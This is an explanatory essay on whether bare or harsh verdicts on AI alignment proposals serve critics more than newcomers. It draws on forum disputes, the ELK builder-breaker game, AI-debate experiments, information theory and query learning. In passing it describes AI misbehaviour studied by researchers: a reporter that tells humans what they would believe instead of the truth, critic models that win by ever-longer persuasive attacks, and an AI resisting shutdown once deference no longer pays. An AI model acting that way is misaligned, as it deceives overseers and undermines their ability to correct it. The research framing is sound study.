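# Does blunt criticism of alignment proposals serve critics more than learners?

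## Four ways to say that an alignment proposal fails

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make advanced AI systems act as their designers intend. An alignment proposal is an idea for doing this, such as a way to train a system or to check its work before anyone acts on it. Proposals range from long technical reports to single sentences in comment threads. None has won general acceptance as a solution for systems far more capable than people, so much of the field's work is finding where particular proposals fail. The critic is someone who judges a proposal, usually with more experience than its author. The learner is an author who is new to the field and wants to get better at it.

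Much of the judging happens in public, on the linked discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some of it happens in contests and mentoring programmes. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered up to $50,000 for a promising new idea. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, had its largest intake so far in the summer of 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. The setting affects what a critic can reasonably do. A mentor can explain an objection in the weekly meeting, while a forum commenter has no time set aside for this and may have answered the same idea many times already.

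### What newcomers propose first

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who had spent that summer training about a dozen people at MATS, wrote that most newcomers arrive with the same few bad ideas. The most common was some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI", such as one that interprets another AI's internals, points out problems in another AI's plan, or helps people design an aligned AI. Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning suggest this first. People who knew less of the standard arguments tended to start with training on human feedback, or with fixing problems as they appear. More theoretical people tended to reinvent methods for inferring what humans want from their behavior, and Wentworth said his own first idea was one of these. He estimated that it usually takes around five years to get from a first idea to plausibly useful work.

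These figures are Wentworth's impression at the time. He did not survey anyone, and he labelled the whole piece subjective and tentative. At least one reader replied that the ideas on the list were reasonable directions for research.

The standing of the most common idea has also changed since then. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* describes automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies. It also reports that Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, still object that people want AI help with this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so they will train the AI on their own mistakes.

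*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery of the user. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas and each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The results also leave Wentworth's objection mostly unanswered, since these methods were scored on benchmarks and the objection concerns work that nobody knows how to score. Still, they suggest that a newcomer's first idea is not necessarily a dead end.

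### The builder-breaker method

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a procedure for turning "this fails" into something a person can work on. It is a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who looks for a case that defeats it.

Their running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it carries out a sequence whose predicted picture people like. The trouble is that a plan which swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, also produces a nice picture. The AI must have worked out that the tampering will happen, or it could not have predicted the picture. So the researchers want to train an add-on, which they call the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. One round of the game then goes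 like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it stays honest on the hard ones.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. Suppose that the AI and the human understand the world through two very different internal models.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the training should produce in that case, namely one that translates what the AI knows into human terms.
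4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. This one works out what a human watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. On the easy cases the honest reporter and the bad one answer identically, so nothing in the training favours honesty. Shown a good enough fake, the bad one answers that the diamond is safe.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions in it.

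A breaker who loses that argument has to find a new test case, and a builder who loses it has to find a new strategy.

The breaker produces a counterexample, a specific situation in which the proposal would fail. It does not have to be likely, because Christiano and his co-authors want methods that hold in the worst case. They fear that a method that works on human-level AI could break soon afterwards, with no time left to invent another. In the vault problem, though, the breaker must argue that the AI understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. The breaker may leave details vague only if they could fill them in on request. If those details can't be filled in, Christiano and his co-authors take it as a sign that they trusted their own intuitions too far.

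Christiano's *My research methodology* shows why the fifth step matters. It tells a failure story against one approach, in which an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. On inspection, the story contradicted itself, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that same computer. Christiano then rewrote the story with a coarser simulation and concluded that the approach still had a problem. Finding and fixing the error depended on his having written the story down.

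Researchers disagree about the spirit of the game. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats it as cooperative because the builder and breaker want the same robust plan and guard against opposite mistakes. A good counterexample should therefore rule out as many similar proposals as possible. A commenter on the essay complained that the habit drives people away from simple methods too early, because once they can imagine a failure, they conclude that the method won't work instead of asking under which conditions it would and running the experiment. The author replied that the builder is free to make that argument.

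### One proposal, four replies

One idea on Wentworth's list is to train a second AI to point out problems in the first AI's plan. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has a concrete version, in which one AI writes a large change to a piece of software and another reviews it. Suppose a learner posts the general idea on a forum. In the learner's proposal, people read the second AI's criticisms, reward it when the criticisms convince them, and then decide whether to carry out the plan. A critic who thinks the idea fails could answer in any of these ways.

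| | With a reason | Without a reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | "Thanks for posting this. I don't think it works yet. You reward the second AI for convincing people that a plan is bad, so it will learn to convince them about good plans too." | "Thanks for posting this. I don't think it works, I'm afraid." |
| **Harsh** | "This is hopeless. You reward the second AI for convincing people that a plan is bad, so it will learn to convince them about good plans too." | "This is hopeless." |

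The harsh replies are blunt, meaning that their wording doesn't soften the negative judgement. The replies in the right-hand column are bare verdicts that the proposal fails, with no reason given. A reason here means a stated flaw that the learner can check, dispute or repair.

After the civil reply with a reason, the learner can do all of those things. To check the flaw, they could train such a critic on problems with known answers and see whether its complaints match the real errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did nearly this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic each scored their share of the votes. The flaw appeared in early runs without a length limit,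 where the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, which the judge tended to accept, and won on almost every problem.

The problem can also be fixed, at least on mathematics. When critiques were limited to 150 words, the judge's verdicts tracked the true answers for much longer than they did without a critic, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6%. Kenton and colleagues add that the limit sometimes keeps the critic from saying enough. A learner who wanted to dispute the objection could cite these results, or an older exchange under Wentworth's post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), where a commenter raised the same worry about critics that talk people out of good plans and called it hard but potentially tractable.

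The harsh reply with a reason contains the same sentence about rewards, so the learner can run the same test and make the same repair. The learner can also see from that sentence that "hopeless" goes too far, because a word limit can reduce the flaw.

After the civil reply without a reason, the learner knows that one experienced person expects the idea to fail. They can ask why, and the friendly wording may make that easier, but until an answer comes they have to guess. There is plenty to guess from:

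- The second AI may learn to persuade rather than to find faults, as in the table.
- It may fail to find a fault that is there. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which one AI can cheaply produce a dishonest argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute.
- It may invent faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but some of the problems were imaginary.
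- People may not know what to ask it about. This is Wentworth's own objection in the 2022 post: the overseers of a smarter system will miss the questions that matter, and cannot get the system to supply them without already knowing what to look for.
- Nobody may notice when it goes wrong, because people turned to it for problems that they could not notice themselves.

These call for very different next steps. The first might need only a word limit. A newer form of debate avoids the second problem on some classes of question, and a learner would have to study whether their own case belongs to one of them. The last, if it is right, is a reason not to use one AI to oversee another as the main safeguard at all. A learner who guesses wrong about which one the critic meant could spend weeks on the wrong fault. A learner who doesn't guess can only defer to the critic, accepting the judgement because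 of who made it, without following the argument. They then drop the idea and are no better at judging the next one.

"This is hopeless" leaves the learner with the same choices of asking, guessing or deferring, but asking is more awkward because the critic has shown no sign of wanting a conversation.

Actual criticism can move from one cell of the table to another. In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth compares using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. An imaginary researcher defends such a scheme and gets only the refrain "THIS DOES NOT LEAD TO RISING PROPERTY VALUES IN TOKYO", until he demands to hear at least how it would fail. Wentworth then gives the last reason in the list above, that such plans are brittle and leave no way to recover when something unforeseen goes wrong. The first half of the post gives readers only a harsh bare verdict,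 but the reason that follows gives them a claim to argue with, and several commenters did. One proposed that the overseeing AI should have no power except to switch the other one off.

### The charge and the positions on it

The complaint against bare verdicts combines three claims, about time, information and status. The first is that the critic saves the minute or so it would take to write a reason, and the learner then spends far longer looking for the flaw. The second is that the learner gets little information from "it fails", because the phrase fits many different flaws and most proposals fail anyway. The third is that, by giving a bare verdict, the critic shows that they rank high enough to dismiss an idea without explaining why. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

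People who say that blunt criticism serves critics more than learners think a critic who replies should normally name the flaw. Others defend leaving reasons out because they think learners gain more from finding a flaw than from being told about it, and that a steady supply of expert objections teaches deference. Wentworth has said that he gives the people he mentors rather little feedback on their ideas for this reason. A third group treats harsh wording and missing reasons as separate faults and wants people to judge each on its own. They consider a complaint about "blunt criticism" ambiguous until the person making it says whether a civil reply with no explanation would have been any better.

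## The complaint as alignment researchers have made it

In a 2021 post about the prospects for safe AI, Yudkowsky named a few researchers whose work he thought well of. He described most of the rest as "a vast desert" of work that seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He did not say what was wrong with each piece. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who also mentored newcomers, objected in comments under the post.

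### Shimi and Bensinger

Shimi allowed that Yudkowsky might see real problems in other people's approaches, but argued that nobody could use a blanket dismissal to fix them. Newcomers often start by reading Yudkowsky, the field's founder, and Shimi worried that they would conclude that no one was doing valuable work. He had mentored three people who thought well about alignment but believed that they needed to learn advanced mathematics first. He blamed this partly on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, best known for work on the logic of ideal decision-making. Several researchers had also written to Shimi privately to say they felt that Yudkowsky had dismissed their results without comment or called them trivial, when the results had surprised even the people who found them.

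One reader asked Shimi to explain how the work he was defending could succeed. Shimi replied that this was a double standard. People who propose alignment methods for the current kind of AI usually publish such an explanation. Someone who says that none of these methods will ever work is making a very strong claim, so Shimi thought they should explain their reasoning at least as fully.

Shimi still answered the question with a list of five promising lines of research, including Wentworth's theory that AI systems learn much the same concepts as people do, and Christiano's work on getting honest answers out of an AI. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, pointed out that Yudkowsky liked much of this list. Yudkowsky had asked Bensinger to promote Wentworth's post in MIRI's newsletter, and had named two others on the list, Christiano and Stuart Armstrong, among the people doing unusually good work.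 A fourth, Evan Hubinger, was on MIRI's staff. So Shimi and Yudkowsky roughly agreed about which work was best but disagreed about whether it was anywhere near enough. Bensinger took that to be the main point of the "desert" passage.

Bensinger also thought that Shimi had misstated Yudkowsky's view in an important way by turning three different faults, "fake", "pointless" and "predictable", into an accusation that everyone else was faking. Bensinger defended harsh remarks about the field as a whole, because he thought that social pressure against them keeps many sciences unhealthy. He was more cautious about unsolicited put-downs of one researcher's work. He agreed with Shimi that many people defer too much to prominent figures. As a remedy, he proposed more argument about the research itself, rather than about who is entitled to judge it.

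Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, told Bensinger that he was misjudging how MIRI looked from outside. Yudkowsky often said that people working with machine learning were pursuing dead ends, and he praised such work so rarely that Shah could list the instances. Shah didn't particularly agree with Shimi, but could see how someone might honestly believe what Shimi had written. Bensinger accepted that MIRI had a low opinion of most of this work.

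Shimi eventually apologized for comments he called aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable. He had understood Yudkowsky to mean that the work was worthless and that its authors only pretended to care. He now took the meaning to be closer to "this may be interesting, but it doesn't bring us much nearer to a solution". He said his real worry was about readers who take Yudkowsky's word as strong evidence without looking at the arguments, and that he should simply have asked for the reasons. A later commenter thought Shimi had conceded too much, since anger was a rational reaction to being put down.

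Shimi's mistake supports part of his complaint. Although he was not a beginner, he guessed wrong about which of several very different claims Yudkowsky was making. A sentence or two of explanation would have ruled out his guess.

Yudkowsky did have reasons, though. Wentworth commented that they were already in Yudkowsky's older essays, and another commenter worked through why some concrete machine-learning projects don't seem to help with much more advanced AI. MIRI also published the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of long debates with researchers who disagreed. The last was between Shah and Yudkowsky, and the organizers planned an open question session after it. But someone with a project in the "desert" would have had to read all this and work out alone which of the general arguments applied to it.

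### Kwa's year at MIRI

Learners who work with a critic in person should find it easier to ask for the missing reason. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a case where asking often didn't work. (Bird Concept and Raemon are the usernames of the two people who asked most of the questions.) In September 2022, Thomas Kwa joined a small research team at MIRI that set out to study the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations when its good behavior does not. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, mentored the team for about four hours a day in one week out of six.

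Kwa complained that Soares and Yudkowsky would announce very surprising views about alignment "in the same tone they would use to declare that grass is green", without really explaining them. Kwa had spoken little with Yudkowsky and was partly passing on what others had said.

Soares did sometimes give reasons, but Kwa found some of them hard to use. One early idea was to train an AI to have some property that would help with alignment, and Soares saw that the AI might not learn the property well. He said that someone could train Kwa to predict the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and Kwa still wouldn't be able to beat grandmasters. Kwa thought the analogy unhelpful. One plain sentence is enough to state the flaw, and a learner could test for it in that form.

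The team also held back reasons. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone's approach was mistaken, and Kwa believed this taught people to disagree with Soares less. Kwa had a long list of disagreements and expected that Soares could persuade him on about a third of them, but he was afraid to raise them all.

The team also lost time to vague verdicts. Kwa wanted more concrete work and asked Soares which side projects he would approve of. They settled on building a program with inspectable workings that could solve a standard kind of pronoun puzzle, and studying how neural networks transfer style. Kwa spent part of several months on these projects, got little done, and asked Soares for advice. Soares then made clear that he had never been very excited about either project and had only thought they might not be totally useless. Peter Barnett, a teammate, said that the team often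 lost several months to work Soares didn't find promising, and that this should have been avoidable. Jeremy Gillen, another teammate, estimated that poor communication with Soares made the project take about twice as long.

Soares added his side after skimming the conversation. Vivek Hebbar, who was setting up the team, had asked him to be a mentor, and Soares was happy to give money but reluctant to give much attention. They settled on occasional meetings, which he described as a grudging compromise. He remembered saying that he didn't see how the side projects would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if there seemed to be something to learn from them. He said he would have been doing small experiments like these himself if he had known a way to solve alignment with them.

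If Soares remembers this correctly, he knew of no reason to think the projects would work. He had no argument that they would fail, so he wasn't withholding a counterexample. A learner can't check or repair a general doubt like this the way they could a stated flaw. It would still have been useful to hear before spending months on the projects, but the two accounts leave it unclear whether Kwa heard it before or after.

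Gillen disagreed with the general tone of Kwa's account. Gillen had joined in May 2023 and learned more in the following months than at any other time in life. Gillen found Kwa's frustration at the lack of concrete problems odd, because they had come to learn how to turn vague confusion into concrete problems. But Gillen's warmest praise was for specific feedback from Soares, who in the last few months looked at the team's research, pointed out where it was going wrong, and gave them ways to avoid similar mistakes.

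Barnett also said that around June 2023 the team finally understood what Soares wanted from them, but thought that this came too late. Kwa, the unhappiest member of the team, had gone part-time in March, so he did all of his full-time work before the explanations improved. The happiest member arrived shortly before they did. This timing fits Kwa's complaint quite well. Temperament may explain some of the difference too, since Hebbar, who was also still excited about the work, said that he was more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems.

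Kwa also gave an example of criticism that would have helped if it had come earlier. Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. He pointed out many problems with their research and with their account of how it would do any good. The main one was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to leave many easy discoveries. The criticism was very negative, but Kwa wished he had heard it sooner because he thought he would then have left sooner. He listed the delay among the drawbacks of the project's secrecy, which had limited what the team told outsiders, so it wasn't caused by a critic who refused to explain. Although this is one person's guess, made afterwards, about what he would have done, it suggests that a reason can help a learner decide to stop even when the project can't be fixed.

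Kwa put only part of the blame on communication. He also mentioned the team's inexperience and Soares's unusual research methods, and said he felt little resentment. Much of the discussion that followed, including an account by the researcher Alex Turner, was about Soares's manner. Kwa was sorry that this drew attention away from the questions about research.

### Hadfield-Menell and Habryka

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, made a complaint that looks similar but is about something else. He developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with Stuart Russell and others. It is a mathematical model in which a person and a robot work together to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot has to learn the goal from the person's behavior, so it has a reason to watch them and, under some conditions, to let them switch it off.

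About a decade after that work, Hadfield-Menell wrote on Twitter that he had dug through the field's jargon, worked carefully for a long time, and seen people from LessWrong reject the result "basically thoughtlessly". He had meant the model as a language for describing some alignment problems precisely, so that researchers could compare ideas. He said that for ten years people had come to his lab and approached him at conferences to convince him that the model didn't solve alignment, which he had never thought it did. The strongest claim he could point to in a follow-up paper was that "giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives leads to safer designs".

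Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the site had discussed few ideas more thoroughly. He counted over 100 posts and at least 500 comments, and said he had spent more than 50 hours on the subject himself and had read the original paper more than five times. He said the misunderstanding arose because people on LessWrong were answering Russell, the more famous co-author, who had talked about the idea in public as if it solved large parts of the problem. Hadfield-Menell had never posted a correction on the site. He said he had explained the point in person many times, and had stayed off the site because he expected a bad reception.

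These critics did have a reason, which they called the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that is unsure what people want can gain by letting them correct it, because their corrections help it learn what they want. Once it has learned all it can from them, it no longer has that motive, and if it has the goal slightly wrong, it may resist being switched off. A learner could check this objection and try to get around it. Hadfield-Menell understood the objection and didn't dispute it, but he complained that it refuted a claim he had not made.

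Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student in the same Berkeley research group as Hadfield-Menell, took a position between the two. Chan agreed with Habryka that Russell had described the idea differently and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't posted on LessWrong. But Chan thought that the site had engaged with the idea a lot, though not very well or charitably, and guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper. Some people inside the Berkeley group had made the same mistake, and so had academic reviewers, who criticized a related paper for not containing a good algorithm when it was never meant to offer one. Chan guessed that it would have helped a lot if someone had spent about 25 hours using the model to analyze a few alignment proposals that LessWrong readers already cared about.

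Chan's view seems the most accurate. The critics gave their reasons at length, and most of the trouble came from arguing against a claim Hadfield-Menell hadn't made. A bare verdict would probably have been worse, because he could not have told from "this fails" that his critics had misread him. But the reasons didn't help him much either, since by his account very few of the critics believed him when he told them they had misread him. A critic can guard against this by first stating what they think the proposal claims and checking that with its author.

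Late in the argument, Habryka wrote that talking with another researcher had helped him see something he had missed in the follow-up paper, and that he now better understood what Hadfield-Menell had been trying to do. Hadfield-Menell did not read this message, because it began by disputing what he had said about academic norms.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had also spent time correcting misreadings of the model, recognized the pattern. He said that anyone who writes on LessWrong that some measure might help should expect replies that it isn't sufficient. He advised authors to begin with a warning that they aren't claiming to save the world, though he thought the site had improved over the previous two years or so. Michael Cohen, who had designed a theoretical AI agent and proved that it would treat human extinction as the worst possible outcome, had a different grievance. Nobody was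 rude, and people gave him objections he could state precisely, such as that the agent would take far too much computation to run. But he was disappointed that they showed no interest in whether anyone could overcome those objections. Habryka suspected Cohen's paper was too dense to attract many readers.

The complaint about missing reasons came up over a comment by Yudkowsky. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, had written a post that assumed that different parts of the alignment problem strongly affect one another, and Yudkowsky's reply began "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Kulveit found the reply arrogant and said that it didn't seriously consider what would follow if the assumption were true. Habryka disliked the tone but thought that Yudkowsky had made a relevant argument. He considered it a much more real problem that people on LessWrong, including core contributors,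 fairly often call things "obvious" or "widely known to be false" to put someone down. This is close to what Kwa had said about MIRI, even though Habryka had defended the site more firmly than anyone else in this dispute.

### Who speaks up

People who criticize Yudkowsky also leave out their reasons. In 2023 Nicholas Kross, a writer on LessWrong, came across a post about how to get Yudkowsky to notice that he was doing something obviously bad, and either stop or go away. The post linked to a tweet with much the same message, but Kross couldn't tell from either what the bad thing was. When someone asked in the comments, the person who replied said that Yudkowsky was using up respectability that other researchers needed, and that he blamed readers for misunderstanding him when he had been confusing.

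Readers had the same difficulty with this charge, though it concerned Yudkowsky's public conduct rather than an alignment proposal. They couldn't agree or disagree with it until they knew what it was. It was also aimed at one of the most prominent people in the field, so critics who leave out their reasons don't always outrank the person they criticize.

Kross thought alignment researchers especially need to spell things out. Biologists agree on the basics, so they can send someone who rejects evolution to a textbook. Alignment researchers have no such textbook, so a critic can't rely on the reader to fill in a missing step. Kross accepted that small groups with shared assumptions need less explanation.

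These accounts come from people who were willing to complain in public, and most of them were not beginners at the time. The people whom bare verdicts harm most may be much harder to hear from. Hadfield-Menell began his complaint with the story of an economist who published a paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. Commenters attacked the paper's assumptions and ignored what followed from them, and as far as Hadfield-Menell knew, the economist never worked on alignment again. Habryka suspected that the story left something out, because years of moderating had taught him that an aggrieved person's summary rarely captures both sides fairly. Hadfield-Menell would not give details that might identify the economist, so outsiders can't check the original exchange to see whether Habryka was right.

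It is also uncertain how many people share the complaint. Hadfield-Menell expected that at least four out of five trained researchers who try to engage with LessWrong have an experience like his, but he hadn't counted. Shimi took some comfort from upvotes and private messages of support, but Bensinger warned him that people may offer such support because they share the frustration, without having checked whether the claims are true.

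Testimony like this is good evidence that the problem exists and shows how it comes about, since Kwa can describe the months that went into the side projects and Shimi can say what he misunderstood. But it can't show how often bare verdicts do harm, because the people who speak up are not a fair sample. Some learners must have read a one-line dismissal, quickly dropped a bad idea and moved on to a better one, and they had little reason to write a post about it.

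## What a bare verdict costs and how much it tells

Suppose a critic needs one minute to write "this fails" and six minutes to write it with a reason, and a learner who gets only the verdict needs five hours to find the flaw. These figures, like those in the sums below, are illustrative. Leaving out the reason saves the critic five minutes and takes the learner 300, so it is a net gain for the two of them only if an hour of the critic's time is worth more than 60 hours of the learner's, or about a week and a half of full-time work.

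Some reasons take much longer to write, because a critic may feel sure that something is wrong and still need an hour to work out what. If the reason takes 61 minutes, the critic saves a full hour by leaving it out, and the ratio falls from 60 to 5. A leading researcher's hour could plausibly be worth more than five of a beginner's. The complaint about time is therefore strongest when the critic already knows the flaw and could state it in a sentence or two.

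An explanation saves more learner time per hour of the critic's time when several learners have the same idea, which is common if Wentworth is right that most newcomers arrive with the same few. If ten of them read one public explanation that took an hour to write, it saves 50 learner hours. Even if it took eight hours to write, it would save a little over 6 learner hours for each hour the critic spent. After that, the critic can answer each new learner with a link, which takes no longer than a bare verdict.

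The search may also teach the learner something. If the five hours are worth as much as four hours of ordinary study, the learner has really lost only one. The ratio is then 12 for the six-minute reason and 1 for the 61-minute reason. In general, leaving out the reason pays when the critic's hour is worth more than

n × (L − T) / c

learner hours, where n is the number of learners, L is the hours each spends searching, T is the hours of ordinary study that the search replaces, and c is the extra hours the critic needs to give the reason. If T is larger than L, the result is negative, and the learner is better off without the reason even if it costs the critic nothing. Much of the disagreement about bare verdicts is really about the size of T.

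The formula assumes that every learner looks for the flaw and finds the right one. In practice, some will drop the idea at once, and others will settle on the wrong flaw.

### How many bits are in "it fails"

The second claim in the complaint is that a bare verdict contains little information. The usual measure of information comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which founded information theory. It treats a message as a selection from a set of possible messages, so the amount of information depends on what else the sender might have said. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Later writers call this quantity the message's surprisal, because it is large for unlikely messages and close to zero for those everyone expected.

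Suppose 95% of first proposals fail and the learner knows this. "It fails" then carries −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits. "It works" would carry 4.32 bits, but the learner will hear it only one time in twenty. The average over both verdicts, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.29 bits. Shannon calls this average the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, with one term for each possible message.

Suppose a failed proposal could have any one of eight flaws, all equally likely. Naming the right one adds log₂ 8, or 3 bits, about 40 times what the learner got from "it fails".

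Shannon derived this formula partly from the requirement that the total stay the same when a choice is split into two stages. A critic's full answer has two stages, a verdict and then, if the verdict is bad, a flaw. The verdict contributes 0.29 bits on average. The flaw contributes 3 bits in the 95% of cases where there is one, or 2.85 bits on average. The full answer therefore averages 3.14 bits, and a critic who gives only the verdict leaves out about nine tenths of it.

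The exact share depends on assuming that the eight flaws are equally likely. If one flaw accounts for 65% of failures and the other seven for 5% each, naming the common flaw adds only 0.62 bits, while naming a rare one adds 4.32. An informed learner gains fairly little from a stock objection, as from "it fails", because both were already likely.

Everything so far applies to learners who know how often first proposals fail, and many newcomers probably don't. A learner who gave the idea a 60% chance of working gets 1.32 bits from "it fails", provided that they trust the critic completely. Overconfident learners therefore learn the most from a bare verdict, and they learn a good deal. But most of that information is about first proposals in general. If the learner had read beforehand that 95% of them fail, and had accepted that this applied to their own idea, they would already have had 1.25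 of the 1.32 bits. A mentoring programme could tell all its newcomers the failure rate on the first day.

### "No" with and without a counterexample

Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of the same comparison. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner who tries to identify a hidden rule by proposing complete answers to a teacher. The teacher replies "yes", or "no" with a counterexample. In the restricted version, the teacher says only "yes" or "no".

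Angluin illustrates this with poker. The hidden rule determines which of two hands wins, and the learner proposes that the first hand wins whenever it has two or three cards of the same value. The teacher says no, and shows a pair of twos losing to a pair of jacks. The learner can see from this that the value of the pair matters, which a plain "no" would not have revealed.

A number-guessing game shows how much information a bare verdict can leave out. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) discusses a job-interview question in which a player must find a number between 1 and 100 and hears "high" or "low" after each wrong guess. A player who always guesses the middle of the remaining range needs at most seven guesses. If the player heard only "wrong", each guess would rule out just one number, and an unlucky player would need all 100. The first "wrong" carries about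 0.01 bits of information, whereas "high" or "low" after a guess in the middle carries about one bit.

Wissmann also proves a much more general result, with every step checked by software. The hidden object is now an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. The learner may test single strings or propose whole machines. If the teacher gives no counterexamples, no method can guarantee finding the automaton within a number of questions that is polynomial in its size (roughly, a fixed power of it).

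A lock with two buttons that opens for exactly one sequence of 20 presses illustrates the proof. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences. Whether the learner tries a sequence or proposes a design for the whole lock, the teacher can answer "no" in a way that eliminates at most one of them, so the learner may need over a million questions. With counterexamples, the learner could finish almost immediately by proposing a lock that never opens. The only sequence this design gets wrong is the secret code, so the teacher has to reveal it. For any machine of this size in a closely related class, Wissmann's bound works out to 1,634 questions if the counterexamples are no longer than 20 symbols.

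Some counterexamples are less useful. Suppose the learner must propose one specific code each time and may not propose a lock that never opens. Angluin shows that an unhelpful teacher can then return the learner's own guess as the counterexample, since the guessed lock opens for that code and the real one does not. This counterexample is correct but gives the learner no more information than "no" did, so the learner is back to eliminating codes one by one. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) points out that the difficulty comes from letting the teacher pick the worst counterexample. The two locks differ only on the guess and the secret, so a teacher who picked between those codes at random would reveal the secret half the time, after about two wrong guesses on average.

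Critics can also give unhelpful reasons. "This fails because it wouldn't keep a powerful AI safe" is phrased as a reason but only restates the verdict. A useful reason also rules out other proposals the learner might have tried next.

A human learner would lose less than the theorems imply, because the theorems cover the worst case and assume a learner who knows nothing about the subject. Someone who has read a few papers on alignment can often guess where an idea is weak. But beginners have the least of this knowledge, so they are closest to the learner in the theorems.

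### Whether to believe the critic

The figure of 1.32 bits applies to a learner who trusts the critic completely. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how far to believe a report. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that the critic would say "it fails" about a bad idea divided by the chance that they would say it about a good one. If the two chances are equal, the verdict is no evidence about the idea.

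Suppose a harsh critic rejects 98% of bad ideas and 60% of good ones, and a learner thinks an idea has a 40% chance of failing. Out of 1,000 ideas like it, 400 are bad and the critic rejects 392, while 600 are good and the critic rejects 360. Of the 752 rejected ideas, 392 are bad, so a rejection should raise the learner's estimate that the idea will fail from 40% to only 52%. A more careful critic, who rejects the same 98% of bad ideas but only 10% of good ones, rejects 452 ideas, of which 392 are bad. A rejection from this critic should raise the estimate to 87%.

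The two critics are equally good at catching bad ideas and differ only in how they treat good ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.6 for the harsh critic's verdict and 9.8 for the careful critic's. It would take five harsh critics, judging independently, to persuade the learner as much as one careful critic does. Five commenters who all repeat a senior researcher's verdict count for little more than one.

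A harsh critic's approval is more informative than a rejection. If 95% of ideas fail, approval from the critic who rejects 60% of good ideas raises an idea's chance of success from 5% to 51%.

A bare verdict is therefore most useful when it comes from someone known to tell good ideas from bad, but a newcomer can seldom tell who that is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between rival experts. How often a critic has been right is a poor guide when almost every proposal fails. Only one idea in twenty is good, so a critic who rejects every proposal without reading it will be right 95% of the time, though their verdicts carry no information. To expose this critic, the learner would need to see how they handle the few good ideas, and someone would have to establish which ideas those were. That is hard because researchers can't yet test a proposal for controlling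 systems far more capable than people on such a system, and authors often abandon the ideas that critics reject.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts hearing a sports result from a friend who is a reliable sports reporter with hearing it from a stranger. A learner can get to know a regular mentor the way one knows that friend. On a forum, the critic is often a stranger with a high score next to their name.

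An unwelcome verdict can also lower the learner's opinion of the critic. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found in experiments that people revise their view of a source according to how expected its claim was. This can be rational. Suppose the learner thinks their critic is equally likely to be the harsh one or the careful one, and still gives the idea a 60% chance of working. After hearing "it fails", they should raise the probability of failure from 40% to 65%, but they should also lower the probability that the critic is careful from 50% to 38%, because careful critics reject fewer ideas. A learner who knew that 95% of proposals fail would barely change their opinion of the critic. So an overconfident beginner, who has the most to learn from a bare verdict, also has the most reason to discount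 it. How large these shifts should be depends on the model, and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, show that the leading models differ in their assumptions and resulting behavior.

A reason the learner can check avoids much of this difficulty, because they can test it without knowing anything about the critic. If the reason is right, the learner also has some evidence that this critic can find real flaws, and can give more weight to the critic's next bare verdict. A reason the learner can't check doesn't help in this way. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that the strength of an argument and the reliability of its source multiply each other's effect, so even a good argument loses much of its force when the listener doubts its source.

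### Information and value

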